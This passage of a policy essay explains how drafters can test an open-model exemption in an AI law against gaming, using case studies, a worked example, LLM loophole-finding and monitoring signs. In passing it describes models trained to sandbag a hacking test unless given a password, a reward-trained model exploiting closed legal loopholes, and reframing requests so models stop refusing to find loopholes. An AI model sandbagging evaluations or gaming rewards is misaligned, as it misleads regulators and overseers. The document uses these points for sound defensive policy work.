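Chilson opposed the bill and chose scenarios that made it look dangerous. Nobody could check his predictions because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that Newsom then formed a working group whose report informed a later law, SB 53. Despite these limits, drafters of an exemption should use scenarios as Chilson did, as well as playing the part of the firm. For example, an official who dislikes open models could interpret "adequate documentation" so strictly that no volunteer project would qualify. Chilson also suggested, but did not work through, a scenario closer to gaming, in which an auditor follows the letter of the law while pleasing its client.

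appliedAI, a German industry initiative, was one of two groups that tested drafts of the EU AI Act on real cases. In *AI Act* (2023), it tried to classify 106 business uses of AI. It judged 19 to be high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited, but could not classify the other 42. The high-risk share was therefore between 18% and 58%, whereas the European Commission had expected 5% to 15%. The sample came from a public library of examples and does not represent the whole market, but the number of unclear cases is still a useful warning. appliedAI expected companies in doubt to assume the stricter category. If the terms of an exemption were unclear, cautious developers would likewise assume that they did not qualify, while bolder ones would claim it. A test should therefore record "unclear" as a result and count it as a fault in the draft.

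In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) scored ten developers on 12 of the draft's 22 duties for large models. Two of the researchers scored every developer independently before the group settled the final scores. Drafters can test an exemption the same way, since a condition that two careful readers apply differently probably needs rewriting. Open developers did well on disclosing data and computing resources, where EleutherAI scored 19 out of 20, while closed developers did better on duties concerning a model's use after release, where Google's PaLM 2 scored 11 out of 12. Such scores help drafters see which duties an open release already fulfils and which it makes harder to meet.

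*The Games They Will Play* (Avi-Yonah, Batchelder and colleagues, 2017) is the most thorough attack on a draft law from the firm's side. In December 2017, its thirteen authors, all American tax experts, listed ways to exploit the tax cuts then before Congress. The Senate's version gave a lower rate to owners of certain businesses but not to employees, so junior lawyers could qualify for the lower rate by resigning, forming a partnership and selling the same work back to their old firm. The experts also listed drafting mistakes that would penalise ordinary taxpayers, and they suggested fixes, noting the burden some of these would place on honest companies.

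The experts published their paper too late. The Center for Public Integrity reports that both chambers had already passed their versions of the bill when it appeared on 7 December. The experts posted a revision on 18 December, and Congress passed the final bill within two days. They had warned that states would restructure their taxes to get around a new limit on deductions. Several states then let residents give money to state-linked funds in place of some of their tax, and the tax authority had to propose rules against it. Congress quickly corrected one mistake, which favoured farmers who sold grain to cooperatives, but only after Democrats obtained tax cuts for low-income housing in exchange. The experts also missed at least one problem, that some countries would tax the profits American companies tried to bring home.

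### A worked example

Suppose an AI law has three sections. Section 1 requires developers to file a description of how they trained and tested each model. Section 2 requires them to give instructions to firms that build on it. Section 3 requires safety testing before release for any model that does well on a published test of hacking ability. The legislature wants to encourage releases that small firms and researchers can use and adapt, without weakening safety testing. Its first draft of an exemption reads:

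> A developer that publishes the weights and documentation of an open AI model is exempt from this Act. A model is open if anyone may download it free of charge.

The easiest way to qualify is to post an old, unwanted model with a page of description, perhaps in an afternoon. Because the draft exempts the developer rather than the model, the firm would then have no obligations for its best closed model either. The draft also sets no standard for documentation or licence terms, so a firm could let people download a model but forbid commercial use and still qualify. Finally, the exemption covers everything in "this Act", including the safety tests.

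Five releases show what these faults would do:

- A university publishes a medical model under Apache 2.0, with code and clear instructions. It withholds some of the training data because it consists of patient records.
- Olive publishes a well-documented model, but any company with more than 10,000 users needs its permission.
- Poplar publishes weights in a file format that only its own software can read. Its documentation says that "performance may vary".
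- Quince publishes a small model with everything needed to use it, under Apache 2.0, and sells access to a larger one.
- Rowan, a chip maker, has a model that can break into company networks. It expects the model to fail a safety test, so it publishes the weights under Apache 2.0 with good instructions. It loses little by giving the model away, because people will buy its chips to run it.

Only Rowan's model does well enough on the hacking test for section 3 to matter.

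| Release | Legal result | Result the purpose calls for | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Exempt | Exempt | None |
| Olive | Exempt | Not exempt | Too lenient |
| Poplar | Exempt | Not exempt | Too lenient |
| Quince's small model | Exempt | Exempt | None |
| Quince's large model | Exempt | Not exempt | Too lenient |
| Rowan | No paperwork, no safety test | No paperwork, but a safety test | Too lenient |

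Whether Olive qualifies for the exemption depends on how the legislature has stated its purpose. A limit of 10,000 users would stop a small firm from using the model as soon as its product succeeded. But if Olive had set the limit at 700 million, as Meta did for Llama, every small firm and researcher could use the model, and the stated purpose would give no reason to refuse the exemption. A legislature that wants to exclude Llama's licence has to add another purpose, such as letting large companies compete with the developer.

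An alarmed drafter might respond to the four errors by tightening everything:

> A model is exempt from this Act if its developer publishes the weights, all the training data and everything an engineer needs to run the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it for any purpose. The exemption does not apply if the developer sells access to any AI model, or if the model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

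This excludes Olive, Poplar and Quince's large model, as intended. But the university loses the exemption because it protects its patients' records. Quince loses it for its small model because it sells a large one, and may well stop publishing the small model.

Rowan, meanwhile, is still exempt. It distilled its model from a larger one to stay under the computing limit, and it is happy to publish the training data. The drafter has limited one way of making a model powerful but left Rowan's reason for publishing untouched. A second redraft removes that reason by no longer waiving the safety test:

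> A model is exempt from sections 1 and 2 if its developer publishes the weights and everything an engineer needs to run and fine-tune the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it for any purpose. Each model qualifies separately, whatever else its developer sells.

| Release | Result the purpose calls for | First redraft | Second redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Exempt | Not exempt (too strict) | Exempt |
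| Olive | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Poplar | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Quince's small model | Exempt | Not exempt (too strict) | Exempt |
| Quince's large model | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Rowan | No paperwork, but a safety test | No paperwork, no safety test (too lenient) | No paperwork, but a safety test |

The first redraft reduced the errors from four to three, but two of the three now affected honest developers. The second redraft gets every row right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the drafter wrote it with these releases in mind. Someone who has not seen the redraft should now invent new releases to test it.

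For example, a volunteer group whose licence forbids unlawful mass surveillance would not qualify for the exemption, because the licence does not allow use "for any purpose". The first redraft created this error too, but none of the five releases could reveal it. The drafter could let licences ban named harmful uses, but would then have to stop firms from disguising a ban on competitors as a safety measure.

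Firms could also try new tricks under the second redraft. Quince could split its large model into a useless free part and a paid module, which an anti-circumvention clause should address. Rowan could train its model to do badly on the hacking test unless the user types a password. Yew and colleagues cite research that made GPT-4 and Claude underperform in this way. The official testers should therefore try retraining the model a little, which may reveal hidden abilities.

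The drafter can stop testing when every remaining way to exploit the exemption either costs a firm more than it would save on paperwork or still gives the public a usable model. Because this exemption removes so few obligations, that point may come quickly.

Honest developers are a good source of new test cases, but they may not hear about a bill in time. Open-source groups got California's age-signal law changed only after it was enacted. Slater notes that the original text seemed to make even people who had only contributed code to an operating system responsible for age signals. He argues that open projects need more technical and legal expertise to take part in legislation. A legislature could help by paying a few small developers to test the draft.

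### Using AI models as attackers

AI models can suggest tricks that the human testers miss. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules whose loopholes the authorities had later closed, and removed the fixes. They then trained a language model by rewarding it for plans that scored well in a simulation of the old rules. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but its plans exploited about 61% of those the authorities had closed.

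A drafter can get most of this benefit without training a model. When Liu and colleagues sampled many plans from a model they had not trained for the task, it found about 54% of the publicly known loopholes. Some of these may have appeared in the model's original training data. But it also found about 61% of the loopholes that the researchers had planted in rules for invented worlds, which could not have been in that data.

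The model often refused when asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when asked for the plan with the best score. A drafter could therefore describe a firm, give the model the text of the exemption, and ask for the cheapest release that qualifies.

Liu and colleagues also tried closing loopholes as the model found them, adding a rule after each round of training against every trick that had worked. In five of the environments they continued for 100 rounds, and the model was still finding new loopholes at the end. In the drug patent and credit card environments, it kept the same underlying trick and adjusted its plans to fit the wording of each new rule. The first redraft's computing limit failed against Rowan for much the same reason.

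People have to check the tricks that models suggest. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) changed one step in each of 36 known tax schemes so that it could not work. Three leading models of the time still judged between 12 and 20 of the broken schemes to be viable. Newer models may do better, but a drafter should test them on a few deliberately broken schemes before trusting their judgement. However, one older model in the study invented what appears to be a new and workable tax strategy.

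Another approach is to translate the law into a formal model that a computer can search for loopholes. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) describes a prototype that does this for tax law. Translation takes a lot of work, but a two-sentence exemption is much shorter than a tax code. The harder part would be formalising a phrase like "everything an engineer needs".

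Firms can use the same tools as soon as the draft is public, so the drafter should run them before publishing it and again after every amendment.

### Signs of gaming after the law takes effect

The test will miss some tricks, so the regulator needs to watch for them. Licence changes clustered around the law's start date are an obvious sign that firms are responding to it, but if firms are loosening their licences, the exemption may be working as intended. It is more worrying if a developer adopts Apache 2.0 and stops publishing its models' test results in the month the law starts.

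Most signs also have an innocent explanation, and the regulator needs records that help it tell the difference.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Licences change around the start date | Rivals have adopted freer licences | Dated copies of licences, including those of developers outside the law's reach |
| Documentation gets shorter once a developer claims the exemption | The new model is a minor update | Dated copies of model cards and lists of published files |
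| Several models fall just below a computing limit | Training has become more efficient | Training computation, including for any larger model whose output the developer used |
| Hardly anyone runs an exempt model | It serves a small language or a specialist field | Downloads, independent hosts and modified versions |
| A developer's free models fall further behind its paid ones | The paid models cost much more to run | Results of the same tests on both, repeated every year |
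| A company's new subsidiary or foundation publishes its models | The company wants outsiders to help run the project | Who owns, funds and directs each publisher |

Yew and colleagues expect some developers to go "benchmark shopping", which means choosing tests that make a model look less capable than it is. A missing test result can be a sign of this, such as when a developer stops reporting a hacking test it used for its previous three models. But the test may just have become too easy, so the regulator should ask for the unpublished result.

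Someone should start saving the main AI developers' licences, model cards and file lists while the bill is still in preparation, before the legislature announces the exemption. Many British drink makers changed their recipes before the sugar levy began, so a regulator that started measuring on the levy's first day would have missed much of its effect. A small team could collect the AI developers' material cheaply, because it is public and there are few main developers.

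When the regulator finds a trick, it can warn others without explaining how to copy it. The US tax authority keeps a public registry of "listed transactions", tax schemes it has identified as abusive. Blair-Stanek and colleagues took 29 of their 36 schemes from this registry. Each scheme required at least nine hours of expert work, partly because the public descriptions leave out details needed to carry it out. An AI regulator could publish a similar list and ask developers to state in their release-day declaration whether they have used any of the listed tricks.

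These records won't show which honest developers gave up. The regulator could ask everyone who starts a declaration but never files it what stopped them, and ask the same of small developers who have switched from publishing weights to selling access. If several name the same condition, the drafter should test that condition again.
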